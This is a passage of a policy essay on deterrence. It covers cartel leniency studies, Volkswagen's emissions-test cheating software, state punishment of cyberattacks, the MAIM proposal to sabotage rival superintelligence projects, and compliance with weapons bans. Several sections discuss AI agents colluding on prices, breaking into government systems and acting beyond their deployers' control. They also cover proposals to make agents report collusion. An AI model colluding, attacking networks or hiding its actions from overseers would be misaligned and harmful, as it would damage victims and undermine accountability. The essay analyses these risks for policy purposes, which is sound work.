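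The economist Nathan Miller had to estimate the effect of this policy from the cartels that the authorities discovered (*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, 2009). His model predicts that discoveries will jump if confession makes existing cartels easier to find. If the policy also deters new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level because fewer cartels remain. American cases between 1985 and 2005 fitted this pattern. The later fall could also mean that surviving cartels had learned to hide better, so the evidence for deterrence is less direct than the evidence for detection.

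Other studies found mixed results. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) examined 524 cartels prosecuted in the United States between 1961 and 2013. It found that the stronger immunity policy had no significant effect on how quickly cartels broke up, but there were signs that fewer formed. *Prosecution and Leniency Programs* (Sauvagnat, 2010) contrasts Miller's result with a study that found no clear deterrent effect from Europe's first leniency programme, introduced in 1996. That programme did not guarantee full immunity to the first company to confess.

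Europe's authorities have since relied heavily on confessions. Borrell, García and colleagues (2019) report in *25 Years of Leniency Programs* that 60 of 89 European cartel investigations began after a company applied for leniency. But Zhou and Gartner found in *Delays in Leniency Application* that companies often apply long after their cartel has collapsed, when a confession can help the authorities punish the cartel but is too late to stop it.

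A laboratory experiment by Le Coq, Spagnolo and colleagues suggests why immunity might deter cartels from forming. When the first participant to report received immunity, high fines strongly discouraged participants from colluding, even if there was no chance that an outsider would catch them. They mainly feared that their partners would report them.

### When the accomplices are software

A firm that uses agents instead of human accomplices has less reason to fear betrayal. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes restoring the risk of betrayal by offering leniency to agents that report collusion. The first agent to abandon a collusive plan and hand over its logs would escape punishment, and agents that reported later would receive less protection. Punishment could mean a lower score in training, access to fewer tools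 or exclusion from a marketplace. A platform could also add agents whose job is to report the others.

Idowu and colleagues acknowledge that it can be very hard to work out which agent caused the collusion, and that a developer can cheaply replace a punished agent.

The proposal is also harder to apply when one firm uses its own agents against a rival. Rhône-Poulenc confessed because it could save its own money at the expense of Roche and BASF, but seven hundred copies of a model working for the same company have no separate money to save. The company can also delete any agent that seems likely to report it, and has no reason to train its agents to value immunity. The proposal would work better on a marketplace whose operator controls the rules for everyone's agents.

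Ordinary leniency could still work when pricing agents from several firms collude, because the firms remain separate and any of them could confess. But if the agents learned to keep prices high without an agreement, there might be no offence to confess. Lawmakers would first have to make it illegal for a firm to keep running such agents once it knew what they were doing.

When a single firm carries out an attack, the best candidates for immunity are the individuals involved, such as the engineer who set up the agents or the contractor who received the stolen files. American competition law has offered immunity to individuals as well as companies since 1994. An engineer who could go to prison for hacking might value a similar offer highly.

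### Volkswagen's illegal software

Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows that a large company can knowingly use illegal software for years. The company wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, but around 2006 its engineers realised they could not meet the pollution limits with a design customers would want. They wrote software that recognised official tests, fully switched on the pollution controls during them, and weakened the controls on the road.

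Some employees objected. Volkswagen admitted in its 2017 guilty plea that a supervisor decided to continue and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. The company eventually sold about 11 million cars with such software worldwide, including nearly 600,000 in the United States.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the fraud almost by accident. In 2013 they used portable equipment to measure emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads, for a study commissioned by a clean-transport nonprofit. One Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen gave American regulators false explanations for more than a year. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed his supervisors and told the regulators about the software. The company confessed the following month, about seven years after American customers began buying the cars.

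How far up Volkswagen knowledge of the diesel emissions cheating reached is still disputed. American courts sentenced an engineer to 40 months in prison and a manager to seven years. In 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers. American prosecutors also charged Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive. He denied wrongdoing, and his trial in Germany stopped because of his health.

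The emissions scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, including $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties. A severe penalty does not deter people who don't expect it, and Volkswagen's managers seem to have expected far less. The company later pointed out that the largest previous American fine of this kind was $100 million for 1.1 million cars, or about $91 a car. At that rate, Volkswagen would have been fined about $54 million for its American cars. The $100 million fine dates from 2014, so it cannot explain the original decision to cheat, but it may explain why managers kept lying after the road tests.

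Volkswagen's exposure did not stop all other manufacturers from cheating on emissions. Hino, a truck maker in the Toyota group, pleaded guilty in 2025 to a scheme in which its engineers submitted false emissions data until 2019. The engine maker Cummins paid $1.675 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle American authorities' allegations that it fitted illegal devices to pickup trucks up to the 2019 model year. These cases show only that Volkswagen's penalty did not deter everyone, because nobody can count the companies that quietly removed similar software.

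Better detection may have achieved more. From 2017 the EU required new car models to pass tests on real roads, where manufacturers could no longer rely on software that recognised laboratory tests. Nitrogen oxide emissions from new diesel cars then fell sharply, although the technology had also improved by then.

While Volkswagen was using software to cheat emissions tests, it also agreed with BMW and Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler reported the agreement and avoided a fine of about €727 million, and the other two paid €875 million between them. No rival carmaker took part in the test cheating, so none could gain by confessing to it. The same would be true of an attack by a firm's own AI agents.

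### Applying this evidence to agents

Volkswagen's employees also show that human accomplices can keep a secret for a long time. After the scandal broke, the company promised not to dismiss or sue staff who came forward, and about 50 did. Suppose all 50 had known for eight years and each had an independent 1 per cent chance a year of telling the authorities. The chance that none would tell is 0.99^400, or less than 2 per cent. Unless most of them learned of the fraud late, each one's real chance of telling was probably well below 1 per cent a year. Replacing such employees with AI agents may therefore remove less of a safeguard than it seems. The change matters more where the law offers whistleblowers money or immunity, since those offers can't work if hardly anyone is left to accept them.

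A clearer difference is that AI agents can act much faster than cartels. The cartels that Levenstein and Suslow studied lasted about six years on average, which gave investigators and disloyal members many chances to expose them. The agents that broke into Taiwanese government systems took only four days. An inspector who comes once a year will almost never see such an attack in progress and will have to rely on records. If a firm keeps its agents' logs for 30 days, those records will cover only about 8 per cent of the year.

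When firms keep their agents' logs, inspectors could know more about the agents than regulators knew about Volkswagen's cars. An agent's log can contain its instructions and every command it ran, whereas researchers at West Virginia University had to infer Volkswagen's cheating from exhaust emissions. But a firm could delete its logs, just as around 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi destroyed documents as the investigation approached. Logs are safer evidence if someone other than the deployer keeps a copy.

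Lawmakers could overestimate deterrence if researchers leave studies that find no effect unpublished. Simpson and colleagues found little sign of this. In seven of the nine categories where they could compare the two, unpublished studies showed more deterrence than published ones. Undiscovered crimes are a bigger problem, because they are missing from almost every dataset. If a court ever forced one large AI supplier to open its records, researchers could repeat the Andersen comparison. They could count the attacks discovered among that supplier's customers and among other suppliers' customers, and estimate how many agent attacks normally stay hidden.

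## How states can be punished for using agents

No court can readily compel a powerful state, so when one sends agents against another country, the victim and its allies have to impose any penalty themselves, and doing so also does them some harm. The Stimson Center (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that cyber deterrence depends mainly on political resolve, because companies can help identify an attacker but only governments can punish one.

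A government that weighs only costs and benefits will punish an attacker if:

r × L > C

- L is the damage it expects from the attacker in future.
- r is the share of that damage that the punishment would prevent.
- C is what the punishment costs the government, including any retaliation.

Suppose a government expects $10 billion in damage from a rival's future attacks, and sanctions would prevent a tenth of it. The sanctions are worth imposing only if they cost less than $1 billion. Alliances can make punishment less likely. If ten allies share the damage equally, each gains $100 million from the sanctions, so none would spend $200 million to act alone, even though the group would gain $800 million after costs.

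Attackers therefore know that copying a few thousand files will rarely provoke a trade war. But governments sometimes accept a net loss from punishing one state in order to warn others, so the formula understates how willing they are to punish.

### From public blame to armed force

| Response | Legal threshold | Typical speed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public blame | None | Weeks to months | Warns other targets but costs the attacker little |
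| Indictment of hackers | Enough evidence to persuade a grand jury | One to four years | The accused cannot travel safely |
| Seizure of infrastructure | A court order | Often after years of use | Interrupts attacks until the hackers rebuild |
| Sanctions | Depends on the sanctioning country's own law | Weeks to years | Raise costs but rarely stop attacks |
| Countermeasures | An earlier breach of international law by the state | Days to months | Unclear, because states rarely announce them |
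| Cyber retaliation | Depends on the damage it does | Hours if planned in advance, otherwise months | Temporary disruption |
| Armed self-defence | An armed attack | Hours to weeks | Untested against cyberattacks alone |

The attack on Sony Pictures shows how much faster blame and sanctions can come than criminal charges. According to Friedman's *The US Playbook for Digital Warfare* (2026), hackers backed by North Korea wrecked about 70 per cent of the film studio's computer systems in November 2014 over its plan to release a satirical film. The FBI blamed North Korea within four weeks, and President Barack Obama ordered new sanctions two weeks after that. American prosecutors did not reveal charges against one of the hackers until September 2018. According to *Persistent Enforcement* (2020), a study of American charges against state-backed hackers, the charges covered activity up to August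 2017, including an attack on Britain's National Health Service. The group had therefore continued its attacks despite the blame and sanctions.

By May 2019 the United States had unsealed 25 sets of charges against hackers linked to five countries. Few of the accused ever face trial, because they live where American police can't reach them. The law professor Jack Goldsmith, quoted in WNYC's *Charges Against Chinese Hackers Are Now Common. Why Don't They Deter Cyberattacks?*, considers the charges a very small penalty compared with the billions of dollars in secrets that China allegedly steals. CSIS's *Games States Play in Cyberspace* suggests that if charges take a year or longer to arrive, a state might as well risk its best officers on ambitious, long-running operations. In 2019 CrowdStrike saw no sign that the hacking groups named in indictments were slowing down, TechTarget reported.

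Sanctions can be quicker, but not when many governments have to agree. The European Union can sanction people and firms behind significant cyberattacks from outside that threaten the EU or a member state, according to Digital Watch's *Council of the EU extends cyber sanctions framework until 2027*. All 27 governments must approve each listing. The first list, in July 2020, punished attacks from 2017, partly because the EU had created its legal framework only in 2019. Cyberwarzone, citing Reuters, reports that in March 2026 the EU sanctioned two Chinese contractors and an Iranian one. American officials had accused one of the three, Integrity Technology Group, of running a network of hijacked devices that the FBI shut down 18 months before the sanctions. The analyst Gonzalo Saiz, quoted in Computer Weekly, concludes that cyber sanctions "rarely stop operations outright" but make hacking riskier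 and less profitable.

A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful, such as disabling servers in another country. International law allows it only against a state that has already broken the law, and only to make that state stop or repair the harm. The response must be proportionate, must not involve force and must end when the wrongdoer complies. These conditions rule out countermeasures against most political spying, which breaks no agreed rule. Countermeasures may also come too late to stop a fast attack. The agents that broke into Taiwanese government systems needed only four days. After an attack ends, the victim state can still use countermeasures to press for compensation.

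Armed self-defence requires an armed attack. The International Court of Justice reserves that term for the gravest uses of force, while the United States holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. If a government's agents derailed trains and killed hundreds of people, the victim state could probably respond with missiles. No government seems to have claimed this right after a cyberattack alone. In 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already fighting. In 2022 Albania, a NATO member, blamed Iran for an attack on its government's computers and cut diplomatic relations. Within days it reported another attack and blamed Iran again.

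Governments can also retaliate through computer networks. On the day of the 2018 congressional elections, the United States disabled the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread political messages through fake accounts. The Washington Post found no evidence that this had dissuaded Moscow from launching further cyberattacks. It also described a survey of about 1,000 people, many of whom would not endorse digital retaliation even for a cyberattack as damaging as an air strike. Attackers who know about this reluctance have another reason to doubt threats of retaliation.

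*Expectations of Cyber Deterrence* (2018) explains why no single response can deter every kind of attack. Each kind has a range of reprisals "large enough to be effective but small enough to credibly threaten". A threat of public blame is believable but too weak to stop a military spying programme. Bombing a datacentre over stolen emails would be a strong enough punishment, but nobody would expect a state to do it.

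### The August 2026 seizure

On 26 August 2026 the US government seized the internet domains behind two Chinese hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. QScan searched networks around the world for weaknesses, and QTRouter hid where attacks came from by passing them through hijacked devices. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms Operated and Used by China* (2026) says that the group that ran them was employed by a private company in Nanjing and that the group's victims included the Federal Reserve and the Department of Energy. An FBI official quoted in Greig's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* (2026) said the group exploited devices in more than 130 countries. The group could make an attack look as if it came from the victim's own country.

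The seizure did not require China's cooperation because both platforms depended on fixed web addresses, and an American court order was enough to cut the operators off from them. The government did not have to prove anyone's guilt at trial, find the hackers or risk an armed clash.

It was slow, however. The group had worked for Chinese agencies since at least 2018. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, notes that this was the third such network the United States had disrupted since December 2023. The first had been active for nearly two years before it was disrupted, and the second for more than four. The second contained over 200,000 devices, and its operators tried but failed to stop the FBI from shutting it down, according to the US Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China*. A sister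 network of the first has more than doubled in size since the first was disrupted.

A seizure works more like a tax on hacking than a fine, and the tax is higher the sooner investigators act. Suppose a network costs $10 million to rebuild. If investigators seize each network after four years, its owner loses an average of $2.5 million a year. If they seized each one after one year, the owner would lose $10 million a year. Even that may be cheap for an army or an intelligence ministry, and agents that write software could make rebuilding cheaper.

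The seizure stopped some attacks for a while, which was worth doing, but there is little sign that it changed what Beijing wants. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, presented the operation as part of an effort to "shape adversary behavior". The record seems closer to the cycle Uren describes, in which the Americans discover and disrupt while the Chinese rebuild and hack.

### The 2015 pledge

The most promising example of one state changing another's hacking is the September 2015 agreement between China and the United States not to steal trade secrets for their companies.

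Pressure on China had built up for more than a year. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies such as Westinghouse and U.S. Steel, in the first public American indictment to accuse a state of hacking. The next month, Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had helped military hackers find files on American military aircraft. *Persistent Enforcement* cites later reporting that Chinese officials took this arrest more seriously than the indictment. This fits the deterrence formula, because the officers stayed safely in China while Su went to an American prison.

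In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to sanction foreign hackers and the companies that profit from them. At the end of August *The Washington Post* reported that officials were preparing to use it against Chinese firms, less than a month before President Xi Jinping was due in Washington. Xi sent a senior security official to negotiate. The two presidents announced their agreement during the visit, and Obama never had to impose the sanctions.

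Intrusions by China-based groups fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016, according to the American security firm FireEye. The analyst James Lewis said that the indictments had had "an amazing effect in China", according to Lawfare. Lewis's comments led one sceptic to reconsider in *Maybe Those Chinese Cyber Espionage Indictments Weren't So Dumb* (Wittes, 2015).

Several causes probably contributed to the fall, and the timing makes it hard to tell how much each mattered. FireEye dated the start of the fall to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge, so neither the pledge nor the threat of sanctions can explain all of it. The indictment and Su's arrest fit that date better. FireEye reported that the steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, as the threat of sanctions grew. Xi was also fighting corruption in the army, where some hackers had been stealing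 for private clients, and at the end of 2015 he began to reorganise the army's cyber forces.

The hackers may also have become better at hiding. FireEye could count only the intrusions it noticed, so a smaller number of careful operations would look much like real restraint in its figures. At the time, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, was taking over work from the army, and many analysts considered the ministry's hackers more skilful.

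By late 2017 American researchers were reporting that Chinese theft of trade secrets had increased again, and some attributed the increase to the ministry's larger role. That November prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese company that researchers had linked to the ministry. The company disbanded within about a month, but the thefts continued. In 2018 the US Trade Representative accused China of stepping up economic espionage, and the American government used the accusation to justify tariffs.

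The thefts resumed before the tariffs began, so the tariffs can't have caused their return, but the tariffs may have made it harder to reverse. A threat of sanctions gives a government a reason to behave well only if doing so will spare it the sanctions. Once the two countries were taxing hundreds of billions of dollars of each other's goods, China had less to gain from keeping its promise.

The case still supports a modest version of deterrence. The United States made a narrow demand that China could meet without giving up political or military spying, and it threatened to penalize Chinese companies that valued foreign trade. That combination may have reduced theft for about two years. A demand that China stop using agents for any kind of espionage would be much broader, and the United States could hardly promise the same in return.

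### Two attempts to measure deterrence

A single case like this can be explained in many ways. In *An Unexpected Link between Export Sanctions and Cyberespionage*, Yoo and Lee (2026) analysed 747,716 observations from 2001 to 2020, each covering one country's behaviour towards another in a single year. They found that countries under export sanctions were more likely to spy through computer networks on the countries that had imposed the sanctions.

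Spying might cause sanctions as well as result from them. To allow for this, Yoo and Lee first estimated how likely each country was to face sanctions, then included what that estimate left unexplained when they predicted espionage. This works only if the first step uses a factor that affects sanctions but has no separate effect on spying, and such a factor is hard to find. Their data also cover only known incidents, and a government that has just imposed sanctions may look harder for spies from the country it sanctioned.

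The result concerns controls on technology exports, which are not usually penalties for hacking, but it is still a warning about which penalty to choose. In the deterrence formula, G is the gain over the best lawful alternative. Suppose a set of advanced chip designs is worth $1 billion to a country, which could buy them for $300 million or steal them. Buying them would leave the country $700 million better off, so G for theft is only $300 million. If an export ban removes the option of buying, G rises to $1 billion. A financial sanction on the officials who ordered the theft would raise S without raising G.

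No comparable statistical study of indictments seems to exist, partly because states rarely announce that a threat made them abandon an attack. In *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, Booth and Reddie (2026) tried to address this problem with a wargame called Tantalus, collecting data from 394 games and 1,090 players. Players first chose an action in secret, then received any threats from other players, and could change their minds before acting. The researchers could therefore see which attacks a threat had stopped.

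Threats stopped players from launching cyberattacks about as often as they stopped conventional attacks. Threats of cyber retaliation worked less well than nuclear threats. But players made far fewer threats when they expected a cyberattack than when they expected a conventional one, apparently because they saw hacking as inevitable. Booth and Reddie conclude that governments are neglecting an effective way to deter cyberattacks.

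A minister who ignores a threat may lose a war or an office, so the stakes are much higher than for a player in a game. The game may also make attribution too easy and omit the years that often pass before a penalty is imposed. At most, the results show that people do not treat cyberattacks as uniquely immune to threats. Real governments could still fail to deter attacks because their threats are vague, late or hard to believe.

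### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a much stronger threat against states that race to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They worry that such a state could lose control of the system, which would endanger every country, or keep control and dominate its rivals. Either way, the rivals would have reason to stop the project before it succeeded. They might secretly disrupt the model's training, attack the datacentre's computers or even bomb the building.

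Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. But the comparison is imperfect. Mutual assured destruction discourages nuclear attack through the threat of punishment, and it never stopped states from building the weapons. MAIM is closer to deterrence by denial, because the sabotage keeps the project from achieving its goal.

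The proposal depends on five conditions. Rivals must detect a dangerous project in time and be able to damage it badly. Both sides must know roughly which projects would provoke an attack. After an attack, the victim must accept the loss without starting a larger war, and the attacker must leave ordinary AI work alone.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that the first two conditions will last. They accept that rivals can probably see and sabotage today's largest projects, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips. But cheaper methods could make projects easier to hide or move. Security also has to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing the model, yet weak enough to let a rival government in. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in such a world as high. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,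 which would prefer an international agreement to halt dangerous AI development.

The people who protect AI companies are also working against the second condition. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Its top priority is a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets, and MAIM relies on such sabotage.

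To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments announce in advance how they would escalate, build datacentres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside to avoid mistakes. In a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that intelligence agencies can learn a great deal about large AI projects, and that deterrence does not require perfect knowledge or precise limits. Nuclear rivals lived with uncertainty about both, but they mostly had to recognise an attack, which is easier than recognising that a training run has become dangerous.

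The size of the prize raises a further difficulty. Suppose a project costs $100 billion and would be worth $1 trillion to the state if it succeeded. If s is the chance that a rival stops it, a risk-neutral government will continue as long as:

(1 − s) × $1 trillion > $100 billion

Sabotage therefore has to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time to deter the project. With a 90 per cent chance of noticing the project and a 90 per cent chance of then destroying it, sabotage would succeed only 81 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts help, since five independent attempts with an even chance each would succeed at least once about 97 per cent of the time. But each attempt gives the victim another opportunity to retaliate, and a success may only delay the work.

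MAIM also conflicts with a general ban on aggressive agents. A government that wants to sabotage a foreign datacentre without bombing it will probably want to use agents, so it could not sign such a ban in good faith while still threatening sabotage. A narrower treaty might allow sabotage of forbidden projects, but states would then have to agree on which projects to forbid.

### Large projects and small agents

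Even if MAIM deterred states from training a dangerous new model, it would do little about agents built on existing ones. A training project needs a huge datacentre that satellites can photograph. In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, by contrast, the text that the planning agents read cost about $390 to process. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can run such agents on machines rented from datacentres in several countries, and bombing one of those datacentres would mostly harm innocent customers.

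A government might deter attacks by a rival's agents indirectly, by announcing that it would sabotage the rival's next training project if they attacked its power grid. The rival would then risk losing something large and visible, however small its agents were. The threat might be believable for a serious attack on a grid. It would be far from credible as a response to stolen files, and a countermeasure on that scale would be disproportionate under international law.

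Delaying a government's access to new models may still reduce future attacks, because better agents need less human help. But it doesn't protect against the agents the government already has, and the government might rely on those more as a result.

### Disruption and defence below the level of war

Many American officials and scholars have concluded that threats of punishment do not deter hacking that stays below the level of armed conflict. Since 2018 US Cyber Command has tried to disrupt hostile hackers continuously, often inside foreign networks, instead of waiting for an attack that deserves punishment. Just Security's *Disrupt, Don't Indict* argues that sustained disruption would achieve more than occasional indictments and free prosecutors to pursue ordinary cybercriminals.

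The opposing view is that deterrence can work in cyberspace. Its supporters point out that states have been able to do serious damage through computer networks for years, yet none has blacked out a major rival's cities for weeks in peacetime. Chinese hackers used the first of the three networks that the United States disrupted to enter American infrastructure, probably to prepare for sabotage, but they have not shut that infrastructure down. Fear of retaliation would explain this, but so would the difficulty of causing lasting damage, or a plan to save the access for a war. The absence of an attack does not show which explanation is right, though it does count against the claim that deterrence in cyberspace is impossible.

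These positions can be reconciled. A victim will accept heavy losses to punish an attack that kills people, so the threat is credible, but it will not do so over one stolen database. Attackers keep most of their operations below the level at which they expect a serious response.

Agents strain this arrangement because they can carry out many small attacks. If a state's agents carried out 10,000 intrusions that each did $100,000 in damage, they would do $1 billion in total, but no single victim would have suffered enough to justify sanctions. A government could announce that it will judge such a campaign as a whole. The Stimson Center wants states to say more clearly which acts would provoke a response. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* recommends balancing clear signals with deliberate ambiguity and responding faster to smaller intrusions. Some ambiguity is useful because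 an exact limit of $1 billion would invite a campaign that did $900 million in damage.

Defence avoids most of these problems. A government can fix a weakness without knowing who might exploit it, consulting its allies or risking a war. The fix also works against criminals and escaped agents, which threats against a foreign government would not deter. When deployers use agents because they are cheap, better security can reduce that advantage by raising the number of attempts needed for each success. If one attempt in ten used to succeed and now only one in 1,000 does, the attacker's cost per success rises a hundredfold.

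But someone has to pay for that security. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most serve fewer than 10,000 people. After recent Iranian attacks on water utilities, the government's cybersecurity agency advised taking the targeted devices off the open internet and setting strong passwords. In late August 2026 the White House announced a six-month trial in Texas in which a dozen companies, including Microsoft and Google, will look for weaknesses in water systems. Uren points out that the trial provides no money to hire people to fix the weaknesses the companies find. If basic repairs cost $50,000 per system, a figure invented for illustration, repairs across the country would cost $2.5 billion. That is a large sum for small towns but a modest one for a government trying to deter attacks on them.

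## When states have obeyed bans on weapons

Better security works whatever a rival intends, but it never stops every attack, so governments have also asked one another to give up certain weapons altogether. More than 180 states have promised not to hold biological or chemical weapons, and most seem to keep the promise, although no court could force them to. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, argues that international law works only as far as states can enforce it on themselves. On this view, a ban works only if each government expects to do better by obeying it, at least while its rivals obey too.

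### Restraint in wartime

In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, the political scientist James Morrow (2007) tested this idea on the wars between states from 1900 to 1991. He graded how well each side kept the rules towards each of its enemies in nine areas, including poison gas, prisoners, civilians and conduct at sea. He then compared the grades with the treaties each side had ratified, its form of government and its enemy's behaviour.

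Democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty if they had ratified it, but ratification made no difference to how other governments behaved. When both sides had ratified, each side's conduct followed the other's more closely, so a shared treaty seems to help enemies reward restraint and punish breaches. If the same is true of AI agents, China's signature on a ban would be weak evidence of what China would do. Its compliance would depend much more on whether the United States could detect a breach and respond to it.

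The pattern has other possible explanations. Two armies fighting for survival may both behave badly without either reacting to the other. Studies of past wars have also reached conflicting results, so Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* instead used a survey experiment to test whether public opinion pressures governments to obey the laws of war. The results gave qualified support to the idea that democracies may comply when they expect the enemy to do the same.

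Morrow later expanded the work into a book, *Order within anarchy*. *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review in the New Rambler Review, describes it as the fullest empirical study of when these laws restrain states. The book finds that compliance is worse on issues where soldiers can break the rules on their own. Usually only a high command can decide to use poison gas, but any frightened or angry soldier can shoot a prisoner. The prisoner's army then can't easily tell whether the killer had orders.

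A misaligned agent resembles that soldier. If an American AI agent strayed into a Chinese hospital's network, China could not know whether the United States had sent it, and might retaliate for an accident. Better control over their own agents would therefore make it easier for states to keep a ban on aggressive ones, but it would also make deliberate attacks more attractive.

Morrow also finds in his book that violations come early in wars, probably because surprise helps most at the start. Posner, in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, explains that governments obey when the enemy's retaliation would hurt them more than breaking the rule first would help them. This deterrent fails if the rule puts one side at such a disadvantage that it would prefer a war in which neither side obeyed.

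The history of poison gas fits this account. Britain and Germany both held large stocks during the Second World War, and neither used them against the other. A few years earlier, Italy had gassed troops and civilians in Ethiopia, which had no gas to retaliate with. Both countries had already joined the 1925 ban on using gas in war.

### Would they have complied anyway?

A treaty can look effective simply because of which states join it. Suppose 80 out of 100 states have no interest in a weapon and the other 20 are determined to build it. All 80 join a ban, and so do five of the 20, which plan to cheat. If the treaty changes no state's behaviour, about 6 per cent of its members will build the weapon, compared with 100 per cent of the states outside it. A researcher who compared only these two rates would wrongly credit the treaty with a large effect.

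The political scientist Jana von Stein raised this objection in 2005 to research by Beth Simmons, who had found that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting foreign payments usually kept it. Von Stein found that much of the rule's apparent effect disappeared once she accounted for the conditions that led governments to accept it. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied by comparing governments that had accepted the rule with similar ones that had not, and still found an effect.

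The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, raises the same problem. It recognises five nuclear powers and forbids its other members to build nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. Members and non-members evidently wanted different things from the beginning.

In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the treaty's effect from those prior wishes. They estimated each state's willingness to bind itself from its record of joining other treaties, and accounted for that willingness when comparing members with non-members. States that had ratified the NPT were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports Fuhrmann and Lupu's two main explanations: the treaty gives states better information about one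 another, which makes cheating riskier, and it influences politics inside each country. For example, a minister who opposes a weapons programme can point out that it would break the country's promise.

This answer to von Stein is good but incomplete, because a government's secret wish for a nuclear bomb may not show in its record on trade or fishing treaties. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 quantitative studies with varied results and asks whether statistics can settle the question. Few states have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases can change the answer.

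Individual cases add some evidence that inspections matter. According to CSIS, no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, and only North Korea has withdrawn. It left in 2003 and tested its first bomb three years later. But Iraq was able to hide a large weapons programme throughout the 1980s while a member, because inspectors mostly visited the sites it had declared. They learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and gave up a secret weapons programme at around the same time, under heavy pressure from the United States. It is hard to say how much the treaty added to that pressure.

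A treaty that only shows which states are willing to accept a ban still has some use, since a government that refuses inspectors warns its neighbours. But it would do little about AI agents. The ban would deter nobody if the only states that joined were those that never meant to attack anyone.

### Biological weapons, chemical weapons and landmines

The Soviet Union helped to draft the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons, and it was one of the three governments chosen to hold the official copies. Soon afterwards it secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Much of the work took place in supposedly civilian laboratories. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected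 to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspection would have been difficult anyway, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. When governments tried to add inspections in 2001, the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose honest companies' secrets.

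Suspicion also made the cheating easier to justify. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe America had ended its own work in 1969. America had ended it, but no inspector could prove that to them.

Syria joined the ban on chemical weapons in September 2013 because it feared American air strikes. The United States had threatened them after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people that August. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international mission removed them from the country by June 2014. The removal was a success because those chemicals could no longer be used to kill people in Syria.

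But the government kept some of its capacity and used it. International investigators blamed Syrian forces for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in April 2017, and for several attacks with chlorine, which the ban allows states to hold for industry but not to use as a weapon. The United States fired 59 missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the sarin attack. A year later, another chemical attack led to more strikes. Russia used its Security Council veto to end the investigators' mandate. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors said that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, far more than Assad had declared.

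The chemical weapons ban has some of the most thorough inspections of any arms treaty, yet the Syrian case shows how much those inspections depend on honest declarations. The rebels, like Ethiopia, had no chemical weapons with which to retaliate. Only outsiders punished Assad, and they did so irregularly.

More than 160 countries had joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but Russia had not, and it laid huge numbers of them in Ukraine. Between June and August 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave formal notice that they would leave the treaty. Finland had joined only in 2012 and had then destroyed about a million mines. Ukraine, which could not lawfully withdraw during a war, announced that it was suspending the treaty instead.

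These governments withdrew lawfully, following the treaty's exit procedure and waiting the required six months. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in, and its foreign minister warned that the departures would weaken the stigma against mines everywhere. Some governments evidently cared about that stigma, but five still withdrew rather than leave a long border less well defended against an enemy that had not accepted the ban.

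The cases suggest that four conditions help a ban survive: the weapon has little military value, outsiders can inspect for it, rivals are bound by the same rule and can respond to a breach, and its use carries a stigma. Stigma seems the least reliable on its own. Moscow and Damascus denied what they had done, which suggests that they cared about their reputations, but fear of disgrace led them to hide their weapons more than to give them up.

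### The arithmetic of reciprocity

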